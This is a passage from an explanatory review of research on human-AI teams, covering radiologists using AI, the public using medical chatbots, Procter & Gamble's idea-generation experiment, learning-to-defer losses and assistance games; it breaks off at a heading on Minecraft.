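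In radiology, that information is often missing because most conditions visible on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading past cases from Stanford's hospital system. The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, gave the probability that each of several conditions was present.

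Every radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the AI's probabilities, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The AI had never used clinical histories, so radiologists who saw them had information that it lacked. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

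The AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical rule that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' unassisted judgements scored 0.88, so the two together could outperform the AI alone. Radiologists who saw the AI's output did not achieve this. Seeing it shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

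The average changed little because large benefits and large harms offset each other. The AI's output helped when it gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that the patient did not have the condition.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain this by modelling how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (0.26, against 0.88 for their own) and neglected correlation, meaning they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. Correlation neglect can explain the harm because it can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight can't, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still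 ends up closer to the best estimate. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimate, but according to the model, someone who allowed for what the radiologist had already seen in the image would have lowered it.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the model to predict, before making the comparison, which cases this mistake should affect, and radiologists did become less accurate on those cases when they saw the AI's output. This supports the explanation, though the researchers had not preregistered the modelling and did not experimentally change how much radiologists double-counted.

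The researchers tested some rival explanations more directly. They offered a random subset of radiologists money for accuracy, which made no significant difference, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the main cause. Most radiologists did not dismiss the AI either. They had seen 50 examples of its output before they began, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. They also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which is evidence against the idea that fear of liability made them willing to raise an estimate but not to lower it.

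Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists behaved, most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI.

### The public and medical chatbots

The radiologists received the AI's assessment automatically, but someone who consults a chatbot has to decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in Britain on ten written medical scenarios. Participants imagined having the symptoms described, named conditions that might explain them, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models,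 or whatever source they would normally turn to.

When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure, so there was not even augmentation, although the models had far more medical knowledge than their users.

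The conversations show where some of the knowledge was lost. Users often left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned a relevant condition alongside incorrect ones, and users did not reliably pick the right one. Correlation neglect is unlikely to explain this, because laypeople have little medical evidence of their own to count twice.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users, because the models alone received a complete written description that no patient would supply. For the same reason, a chatbot's score on written cases is a poor guide to how well it will help the public. Assistance did raise scores in the physician trial by Everett and colleagues. There, the AI analysed each case independently, without relying on the physician's account of it, and the physicians had the training to judge its suggestions. Nobody has randomised people between these two set-ups, so we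 cannot say how much each difference matters.

### New products at Procter & Gamble

The 2024 meta-analysis suggested that people working with AI might do best on creation tasks. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, describes a large field experiment on this kind of task. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing which ones had involved AI.

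Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. Giving AI to a pair raised scores by a smaller amount, about 0.15, which could be due to chance.

This is good evidence of augmentation, but the experiment could not detect complementarity because the researchers never had GPT-4 write proposals alone. That comparison matters because many participants submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. Their knowledge of the business may have shaped what the AI wrote, but GPT-4 might have scored just as well without them.

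Participants first came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. With AI, their ideas were better on average, but they picked the best of their five only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for choosing at random. The chosen ideas were still better with AI, because the improvement in the ideas outweighed the poorer choices. AI helped people more with creating options than with choosing between them, which resembles the split in the meta-analysis.

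A company may care more about its few best ideas than about the average. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 8% from individuals with AI and 6% from individuals without it. The difference between the two groups with AI narrowly missed statistical significance, so it only suggests that a second person still helps when AI is available.

### What separates the successes from the failures

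Across experiments, the best predictor that a person with AI will outperform the better of the two alone is that the person is stronger than the AI, but there are exceptions. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared how well the three kinds of team checked whether published social-science results could be reproduced. AI-led teams did worse than AI-assisted teams, which suggests that people were stronger than the AI at this task. Yet AI-assisted teams did no better than human-only teams, and they tended to find fewer major errors.

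Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up work in which neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI. This also gives little support to the idea that skilled people are better at knowing when to trust an AI. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. If that holds elsewhere, an organisation that wants complementarity should look for people who know their own limits, and not simply for its best performers.

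The failures also had different causes. The radiologists had the AI's full output but combined it badly with their own judgement, whereas members of the public often failed to give the chatbot the facts it needed. Feedback on past cases might help the radiologists, but it would do little for a patient who consults a chatbot once. That patient might benefit more from a chatbot that asks about missing symptoms. Researchers have most often tried adding confidence levels or explanations, but in the 2024 meta-analysis neither made a significant difference on average.

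The ChatBench data from the last section come closer to a randomised test of relative strength, because workers were randomly assigned GPT-4o or the weaker Llama. Both AIs were much more accurate than the workers alone, so the data don't cover tasks where people are stronger. They do show that a designer who aims only for complementarity, where the pair beats the better of the two alone, could choose the worse assistant. Workers using Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone, and workers using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone, but the workers using GPT-4o gave more right answers.

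## How is a model trained for the team's result instead of its own?

An organisation choosing between finished assistants, such as GPT-4o and Llama, can pick the one whose users do best. A developer can also train a model for its users' results from the start. Ordinary training minimises a loss based on the model's own answers. To train for the team's result, the developer instead minimises a loss based on the final decision. That decision also depends on what the person does, so the developer needs a model of how the person will act.

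### Accepting an answer or solving the case

Bansal and colleagues model a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case from scratch. A correct final decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the case loses k points for the effort. People who solve a case themselves are right with probability a.

If the AI's stated confidence, p, is the true probability that its answer is right, the average earnings are

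accepting: p − β(1 − p) = (1 + β)p − β

solving: a − β(1 − a) − k = (1 + β)a − β − k

A rational person accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which happens when

p ≥ c, where c = a − k/(1 + β)

For a person who is always right (a = 1), with 0.5 deducted for effort and a penalty of 1, the threshold c is 0.75. Solving a case then always earns 0.5. The table compares two models this person might use.

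| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with 95% confidence | 50% | 60% |
| Confidence on the remaining cases | 72% | 55% |
| Model's own accuracy | 83.5% | 79% |
| Share of cases the person solves | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 97.5% | 97% |
| Team's average earnings | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Model Y is the better assistant even though Model X is more accurate. Accepting an answer with 95% confidence earns 0.9 on average, so the team earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 with X and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 with Y. X's advantage on the remaining cases doesn't help the team, because the person redoes them anyway. The team using Y makes slightly more mistakes, so it earns more only because the person has less work to redo.

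The ranking therefore depends on how heavily the person's effort counts against the team's result. Y is the better assistant when k is between 0.1 and about 0.68. Below that range, the person solves every case and neither model helps. Above it, effort counts so heavily that the person accepts all of X's answers, and X is the better assistant because it is more accurate.

Developers usually train classifiers with log loss, which rewards a higher probability on the right answer in every case. Bansal and colleagues instead trained for the team's expected earnings, or expected utility, which depends on the model's answer only where its confidence reaches the threshold c. Below c, the person solves the case, so small changes to the model don't affect the loss. Training algorithms work by finding small changes that reduce the loss, so models that started from random settings, and were unsure about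 almost everything, never improved. The researchers solved this by starting from models already trained with log loss.

The researchers tested two kinds of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but this measure depends on the model's own probability estimates. The team's empirical utility, which is based on counts of right and wrong decisions, fell in 9 of the 12, including all eight on real data. For a linear model predicting deaths in hospital, expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while empirical utility fell from 0.80 to 0.765.

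The two measures can diverge because expected utility is higher when the model is more confident in a correct answer. With the numbers used above, a correct answer that the person accepts scores 0.52 if the model gave it a probability of 76%, and 0.98 at 99%. The team makes the same correct decision either way. A model can therefore raise its expected utility by assigning higher probabilities to answers it already got right.

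On one of the credit datasets, the linear model ended up with low confidence in every case. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 48%, and the person had to decide every case, for a utility of 0.5. The ordinary model had done better, with a utility of 0.575 when measured by actual decisions.

Bansal and colleagues found models that are better for the team by cutting each dataset down to two features and searching exhaustively for the linear model with the highest empirical utility. On new cases, these models beat the ordinary ones on four of the six datasets, but two of those four were real datasets, and the gain on each was less than 0.01. The accept-or-solve model is therefore a clear argument that accuracy can be the wrong target, but these results are weak evidence that changing the target helps in practice. The researchers also calculated every result by assuming a perfectly rational user, so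 no people took part.

### When an update breaks the user's expectations

Many users have no reliable probability to go by and instead learn from experience where a system fails. Changing the system can make this knowledge wrong. An earlier paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and a doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

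The researchers tested this with paid online workers in a game. Each worker labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the game compute the right answer, which neither earned nor lost money. Marvin started out 80% accurate, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as all blue squares.

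After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, the updated Marvin made mistakes only on some of the kinds of object it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. These workers did better than workers whose AI never changed. Another group got an equally accurate update that made mistakes on new kinds of object, and they did worse than workers with no update. Their scores settled again as they learned the new pattern, so some of the harm was temporary.

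The game is good evidence that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse, because real people made the decisions and the game controlled everything else. But it exaggerates how much users depend on knowing where the AI tends to be wrong, because workers could not judge the objects for themselves, while a doctor may notice that a recommendation looks wrong.

Ordinary retraining often creates this problem. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new versions were better overall, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old versions had got right. The researchers propose adding a penalty for new mistakes:

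loss for the update = ordinary loss + w × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right)

The developer chooses the weight w. A moderate weight preserved more of the old model's correct answers with little loss of accuracy, but a high weight made the new model noticeably less accurate.

### Learning to defer

In the accept-or-solve model, the person decides when to take over. Other researchers give that choice to the machine, which either answers a case or defers it to a person. An older approach, rejection learning, lets a model decline a case for a fixed penalty, so it declines whenever it is unsure enough. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that the choice should also depend on how good the person is at that case. In their example, a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment should still answer those cases, despite its uncertainty, if the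 doctor is even worse at detecting them.

Their alternative, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty with the person's own loss:

team loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Here s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. Rejection learning is the special case in which the person is equally good on every input.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on real records of criminal defendants and patients, but they simulated the decision-makers with separate classifiers that had one piece of information the model lacked. In one test, they flipped 30% of the simulated decisions for one subgroup, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The model learned to defer to the decision-maker less often on that subgroup and more often on the rest. The best combinations were still more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker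 alone.

The team loss involves both a classifier, which answers cases, and a rule for deciding whether the classifier or the person answers. A developer could train the classifier in the usual way, separately estimate how likely the person is to be right, and defer to the person when they have the better chance. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explain why this can fall short. A limited model cannot get everything right, so it should concentrate on the cases the person gets wrong, which it can only do if training takes the person into account. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn any pattern, separate training would work perfectly, because the best classifier for the team would also be the best classifier alone.

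For example, suppose that 60% of cases are of type A and 40% are of type B. A doctor is right on 95% of type A and 60% of type B, so she scores 81% overall. The developer can build either of two models:

| | Accuracy on type A | Accuracy on type B | Model alone | Model and doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 90% | 60% | 78% | 81% |
| Specialised model | 65% | 85% | 73% | 91% |

With the general model, the doctor should take type A and either can take type B. The team scores 81%, the same as the doctor alone. With the specialised model, the doctor takes type A, the model takes type B, and the team scores 91%. Ordinary training would result in the general model because it is more accurate on its own.

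Counting mistakes produces a loss that jumps between 0 and 1, which training algorithms cannot follow. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers, so the model divides its probability between the real answers and deferral. The loss for each training case is

−log P(true answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

If the person got the case wrong, the second term disappears and the model can reduce the loss only by learning the answer. If the person got it right, the model can also reduce the loss by giving more probability to deferral. A developer can strengthen this effect by reducing the weight of the first term on cases the person got right, so that the model uses less of its capacity on them.

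Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best possible deferral rule, but the proof assumes a model that can represent any function. As they acknowledge, the guarantee may mean little for a limited model, the case where specialisation matters most. Researchers have since looked for guarantees that hold for a given class of models, including in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025).

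The method also needs data that most developers do not have. Each training case must come with both the correct answer and a record of whether the person would have got it right. Mozannar and Sontag tried to reduce the amount of this data needed by using CIFAR10H, a dataset in which about fifty online workers labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. They trained a model on half of these photographs to predict when people make mistakes, then used it to predict mistakes on 50,000 other photographs that had no human labels.

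A typical worker was right on 95.2% of the photographs. The system that trained the classifier and deferral rule together reached 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for one that trained the parts separately and compared their confidence. However, the jointly trained system sent 48% of photographs to people, while the other sent about 21%. The loss had no penalty for using people's time, so part of the higher accuracy may come from sending more photographs to people.

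The team can also do worse than both of its members on anything the loss leaves out. Mozannar and Sontag paired a classifier for offensive tweets with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap between the two groups in how often harmless tweets were flagged was 0.23 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for the moderator alone, and 0.45 for a system that compared their confidence to decide when to defer to the moderator. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap. A developer who cares about fairness has to include it in the loss, as Madras and colleagues did.

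### Learning to complement

The model can also ask a person for input at a price. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) train a model and its policy for asking together. In one version, the policy gives each case a number q between 0 and 1, which represents how much to rely on the person. The training loss is

loss of [q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's answer] + q × cost of asking

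When q is close to 1, the model's own answer hardly affects the loss, so training improves the model mainly on the cases it will handle without help. In use, the system must either ask or not, so it asks when q or the model's uncertainty is high enough.

A second version uses three models. One predicts the correct answer from the case, one predicts what the person would say, and one predicts the correct answer once the person's response is known. Together, they estimate how much the person's response would add to the machine's own prediction (its marginal value). The system consults the person when this value exceeds the cost of doing so. Wilder and colleagues compared training each model separately with training all three together to reduce the team's loss.

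The tasks used decisions from real people. In the first, volunteers for the Galaxy Zoo project sorted images of galaxies into five classes, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the correct answer. In the second, pathologists looked under realistic time pressure for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, and a pathologist with unlimited time provided the correct answers.

Joint training helped most when the model was simple. In the three-model version, it reduced the loss on the galaxy task by an average of 39% for one-layer models and 9% for two-layer models. On the cancer task, it reduced the loss by about 5% for one-layer models and close to zero for the largest models. This fits Mozannar and Sontag's explanation that a model needs to specialise only when it cannot learn everything. Gains also tended to be larger when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice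 as bad as a false alarm, because it then mattered more which mistakes the model avoided.

Wilder and colleagues found that the jointly trained model specialised in the lymph-node slides that pathologists found difficult. About 10% of the slides accounted for more than 68% of the pathologists' mistakes. A separately trained model was wrong on 29% of these slides, while the jointly trained model got them all right. The jointly trained model made more mistakes than the separately trained one on slides where the pathologists were almost perfect, but the overall loss was 2% lower. Only 127 slides had pathologists' answers, so the difficult group contained about 13, and the exact figures could easily change with new data.

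The people in these datasets gave their answers before the systems existed, without knowing which cases would be passed to them. A pathologist who knows that the software has handled the easy slides might read the others more carefully, but might also tire sooner if every slide is difficult. Replaying old answers cannot reveal either effect, so these results show that the division of work suits people's past mistakes, but not that the team would perform as predicted.

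### Several experts and few labels

Most recent research on deferral tries to make it work with more than one person, and with fewer records of what each person gets right. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that adding people hurts performance under the standard way of extending Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several people. In theory it never should, because the system can ignore them.

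The standard extension adds a term to the loss for every expert who got the training case right. All the experts then compete with the real answers for the model's probability. For a given case, the share that training gives to each answer is

(true probability of the answer) / (1 + sum of the experts' accuracies)

Suppose the true probabilities of two possible answers are 80% and 20%. With one expert who is 90% accurate, the target shares are 42% and 11%, a difference of 32 points before rounding. With eight such experts, they are about 10% and 2%, a difference of 7 points. The smaller difference makes it harder for the classifier to learn which answer is better, so its own accuracy falls.

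Liu and colleagues' solution counts only one expert for each training case, the one the model currently rates highest among those who got the case right. The denominator then never exceeds 2, however many experts there are.

They tested this on image datasets with labels from real annotators. On MiceBone, going from two annotators to eight raised the system's error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the old loss, but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with the new one. On Chaoyang, adding annotators raised the error rate from 1.3% to 3.4% with the old loss and from 1.2% to 2.0% with the new one. With another version of the new loss, it fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. The new loss reduces the problem, but whether the problem disappears depends on the data and the version used.

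Collecting many labels from every expert is often impractical, and a new expert may join after training ends. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train one model to recognise an expert's strengths from a small sample of past decisions. It predicts which other cases the expert would get right, and these predictions replace the missing labels. When a new expert joins, the system uses a sample of their decisions to adjust when it defers to them, without retraining.

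With 100 labels per expert, the system correctly classified about 89% of a standard set of photographs, compared with 76% for its classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone. But Ramgolam and colleagues deliberately used a weak classifier, and all the experts were simulated, each always right on eight of the ten kinds of object and always wrong on the other two. Real people's mistakes are less regular, and the researchers warn that inconsistent labels in the small sample can badly damage the results. When they simulated experts who knew only two kinds of object, the two best versions of the system were 0.9 and 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the classifier would have been if it had never deferred.

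Other work reduces the need for labels. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses which expert to consult on each training case, so the developer does not have to pay every expert to label every case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that requires no deferral training. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. This is cheaper and works with any existing model, but the classifier stays unchanged, so it cannot specialise in what people find difficult.

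Experts may also differ in what they know and when they are available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system that keeps learning whom to ask as cases arrive. Its three experts are partly simulated. Their answers come from people's real labels for photographs in CIFAR10H, but the researchers added errors to give each expert different strengths. The system chose more suitable experts than random selection did, though the added errors make the experts' strengths easier to find than they might be in an actual workplace.

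### Agreeing to earn trust, disagreeing to help

Deferral avoids the question of whether people will listen to the AI, because whoever receives a case decides it. When the person always makes the final decision, a model that specialises in their weaknesses helps only if they follow it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, study what happens when trust depends on how the AI behaves. (This is Hasan Amin of Purdue University, not Saurabh Amin, who co-wrote the Bayesian framework.)

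In their human model, people who are confident in their own judgement keep it, whatever the AI recommends. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with probability

r = 1 − (share of their confident cases on which the AI disagrees with them)

Earlier experiments found that people's trust depends heavily on whether an AI agrees with them when they feel sure. This is understandable if people rarely find out the right answer, because agreement may be their only evidence of the AI's quality. In the model, the AI's advice on cases where people feel sure never changes those decisions directly, and only affects whether people listen to the AI on cases where they need help.

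A less accurate AI can be more useful to a person if the person follows its advice more often. Suppose a person is right half the time when unsure. One AI is right on 80% of those unsure cases, but it disagrees with the person on 40% of the cases where the person is confident. The person follows its advice 60% of the time and gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the unsure cases right. A second AI is right on 75% of the unsure cases and disagrees on 10% of the confident ones. The person follows its advice 90% of the time and gets 72.5% of the unsure cases right.

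The AI has to match a person's judgement to build trust, but to improve decisions it has to depart from that judgement when the person is likely to be wrong. Amin and colleagues prove that these aims can conflict within a single model. When they do, each further gain in agreement lowers accuracy on uncertain cases by a larger amount as the model approaches its maximum agreement.

The proof covers only logistic regression, a simple kind of model. A sufficiently flexible network could learn to agree with people on one kind of case and correct them on another, if it could tell the two kinds apart. The claim that one model is not enough therefore applies to models with limited flexibility, as in learning to defer.

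One solution is an ensemble, a system that combines several models. An "aligned" model is trained to reproduce people's own answers, with more weight on cases where people are confident. A "complementary" model is trained to give correct answers, with more weight on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows advice from only one of these models.

Ideally, the system would choose between the two models by checking whether the person is confident, but it usually cannot observe this. Amin and colleagues instead use whichever model is more confident, expecting each to be most confident on the kind of case it was trained for. They prove that this method does almost as well as knowing the person's confidence, provided that both models' confidence is accurate and that the aligned model is the more confident one whenever the person is confident.

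They tested the ensemble on WoofNette, a set of photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. A pilot study collected 4,644 human labels for 500 of the photographs. The researchers used these labels to simulate people's answers and confidence on the full dataset, then used their own model of trust to simulate how people would respond to the AI's advice. The simulated people scored 65.1% without AI.

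| Type of AI | AI alone | Simulated person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble that knows the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Ensemble using the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The ensemble using the shortcut raised team accuracy by 6.0 percentage points over the standard model, and by 4.2 points over a single "behaviour-aware" model trained for the team. Amin and colleagues report these as relative gains of up to 9% and 6%. People were less accurate with the aligned model than alone, presumably because it agreed with them on easy photographs, which led them to trust its advice on dog breeds too much.

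The ensemble scored 82.6% alone and 75.1% with people, so this is augmentation without complementarity. Amin and colleagues also stopped training each model early, at about human-level accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute. The benefit might be smaller with fully trained models, because there would be less need for them to specialise.

The ensemble also combines two networks, while the standard model is a single network. Working alone, the ensemble was almost 13 points more accurate than the standard model, which probably explains some of the team's gain. Comparing it with two standard networks working together would help separate the benefit of managing trust from the benefit of a more accurate AI.

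Most importantly, the test assumed the same rule for trust that the researchers had used to design the ensemble. The results show that the design works if people follow that rule, but finding out whether they do would take an experiment with real users. Under the rule, people also give the most trust to an AI that agrees with all their confident judgements, including the wrong ones. This does no harm in the simulation, because people ignore the advice when they are confident. In reality, a doctor who is fairly sure of a wrong diagnosis might order another test if the AI disagrees with her.

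## What should an assistant maximise when it cannot see the person's goal?

Learning to defer needs a correct answer for every training case. Cancer scans can provide one, because whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on who reads the scan. But the right way to finish someone's essay, program or house depends on what that person wants, and an assistant usually has to infer this from incomplete evidence. If it guesses a goal and pursues it, the person may have to undo the work. Researchers have mainly tried two other approaches. One trains the assistant to stay uncertain about the goal and learn about it while helping. The other trains the assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens next, without trying to infer a goal.

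### The assistance game

In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues described assistance games, in which only the person starts out knowing the shared reward, as "hidden-goal MDPs" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions). Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied them under the name in that title. The version that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use in *AssistanceZero* has these parts:

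- a set of states *s*, such as the possible arrangements of blocks on a table
- one set of actions *h* for the person and another set of actions *a* for the assistant
- a set of reward parameters θ, each describing something the person might want
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward R(*s*, *h*, *a*; θ), which both players receive
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

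Chance picks the starting state and θ from a known distribution, and only the person sees θ. The person's policy, πH, chooses actions using the state and θ. The assistant's policy, πA, can use only the history of states and actions. If R1, R2 and so on are the rewards at each step, the aim is to maximise the shared return

J(πH, πA) = expected value of (R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + …)

Guessing θ correctly increases the assistant's reward only if the guess leads to better actions. The reward depends on what the person wants, not on how they rate the help, so the assistant gains nothing by merely seeming helpful, unlike an assistant trained on people's approval.

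### Two shapes on a table

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates these games with a person and a robot building one of two Tetris shapes. In a simpler version, a table holds one block. The person wants either an L, which needs one block above the first and one to its right, or a row, which needs two blocks to its right.

Both shapes need the block immediately to the right, so the assistant can place that one without knowing the goal. The last block is harder. Suppose that a correct block earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. If the assistant gives the L a probability of *p*, it has three options:

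- Placing the block for an L immediately earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average.
- Waiting a turn, by which time the person's movements will have revealed the shape, earns 0.9.
- Asking, and getting an immediate answer, earns 1 minus the cost of the interruption.

When the two shapes are equally likely, placing a block earns 0 on average, so the assistant should wait or ask. Placing the block immediately is better than waiting only if *p* is above 0.95. Asking is better than waiting if the interruption reduces the reward by less than 0.1. Maximising a reward it is unsure about leads the assistant to be cautious and curious, so nobody has to program it to be either.

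How much the assistant learns by watching depends on how the person acts. Suppose the person places the second block and the assistant places the third. Someone who wants a row starts to the right, while someone who wants an L can start above or to the right. If people who want an L choose at random, then after a block to the right, the probability of an L is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

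An assistant that then completes the likelier shape is right in 75% of games overall. If people who want an L always start with the upper block, the first move reveals the goal and the assistant is right every time. The two orders are equally good for someone building an L alone, but starting with the upper block is better when an assistant is watching.

According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a general proof that the optimal behaviour for a person alone can be suboptimal in an assistance game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games exactly. In the larger games this made solvable, the simulated human acted to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

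This benefit depends on the assistant's model of the person. An assistant that expects the person to be teaching will treat any block placed to the right as proof that the goal is a row. If the person was choosing at random, the assistant will be wrong a third of the time after such a move, and it will have no reason to ask.

An uncertain assistant can also do harm by putting a goal it considers unlikely out of reach. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compares two assistants that are unsure which gem a person wants in a game with doors, keys and gems. The first picked a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and followed the best plan for it. The second chose the action that was best on average across all the goals, weighted by their probability. When the quickest route to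 the most likely gem would have made another gem unreachable, the second assistant kept both within reach. But in a problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, the second assistant failed, while the first sometimes helped by luck.

### A person who is still learning what they want

In the games so far, the person knows θ from the start, but real people often find out what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot helping someone organise a desk while they are still experimenting with layouts. If the robot treats every experiment as a settled preference, it will learn the wrong preferences.

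They model this with a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several arms, each with an unknown average payoff. Regret is the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best arm. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm and the assistant decides which arm to pull. The person sees the payoff, but the assistant sees only the suggestions.

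One simple strategy, called win-stay-lose-shift, is for the person to suggest the same arm again after a payoff of 1 and a random different arm after a payoff of 0. It works poorly for someone playing alone, because they leave even the best arm after every loss. But it works very well with an assistant. The person repeats a suggestion only after a payoff of 1, so the assistant can work out every payoff and play as well as if it had seen them all. Chan and colleagues prove that this pair can match the best possible regret.

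They also trained assistants for five simulated learners, in games with four arms and 50 rounds. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone. Across 12 strategies, regret with assistance was lower when the learner's early choices carried more information about which arm was best (correlation −0.82). So how well someone performs alone doesn't reliably predict how well they will perform with an assistant.

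For four of the five learners, an assistant that assumed the person already knew the best arm did worse than no assistance. A learner who usually chose the arm with the best record, and occasionally a random one, gained 2.13 points with an assistant trained for that behaviour and lost 3.95 with one that assumed the learner already knew the best arm.

The losses can reinforce themselves. Suppose someone tries an unfamiliar option, has bad luck, and goes back to a familiar one. An assistant that copies their most frequent choice will keep selecting the familiar option, so they never learn that the other option is better. Chan and colleagues show that an assistant can avoid this by occasionally trying every option, provided that the person most often suggests the one with the best results so far. In a variant where the assistant chose between acting itself and letting the person act, the trained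 assistant behaved similarly. It first tried the options so that the person could learn about them, then watched which one the person chose, and then selected that one itself.

The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift comes partly from the rules of the game. The person loses nothing by making a suggestion, because the assistant can ignore it, so they can use suggestions purely as a signal. The strategy was less useful in variants where the person's choices took effect. The learners were all simple programs, and real people may behave quite differently, although *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extended the model to people who avoid risk.

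### Building houses in Minecraft

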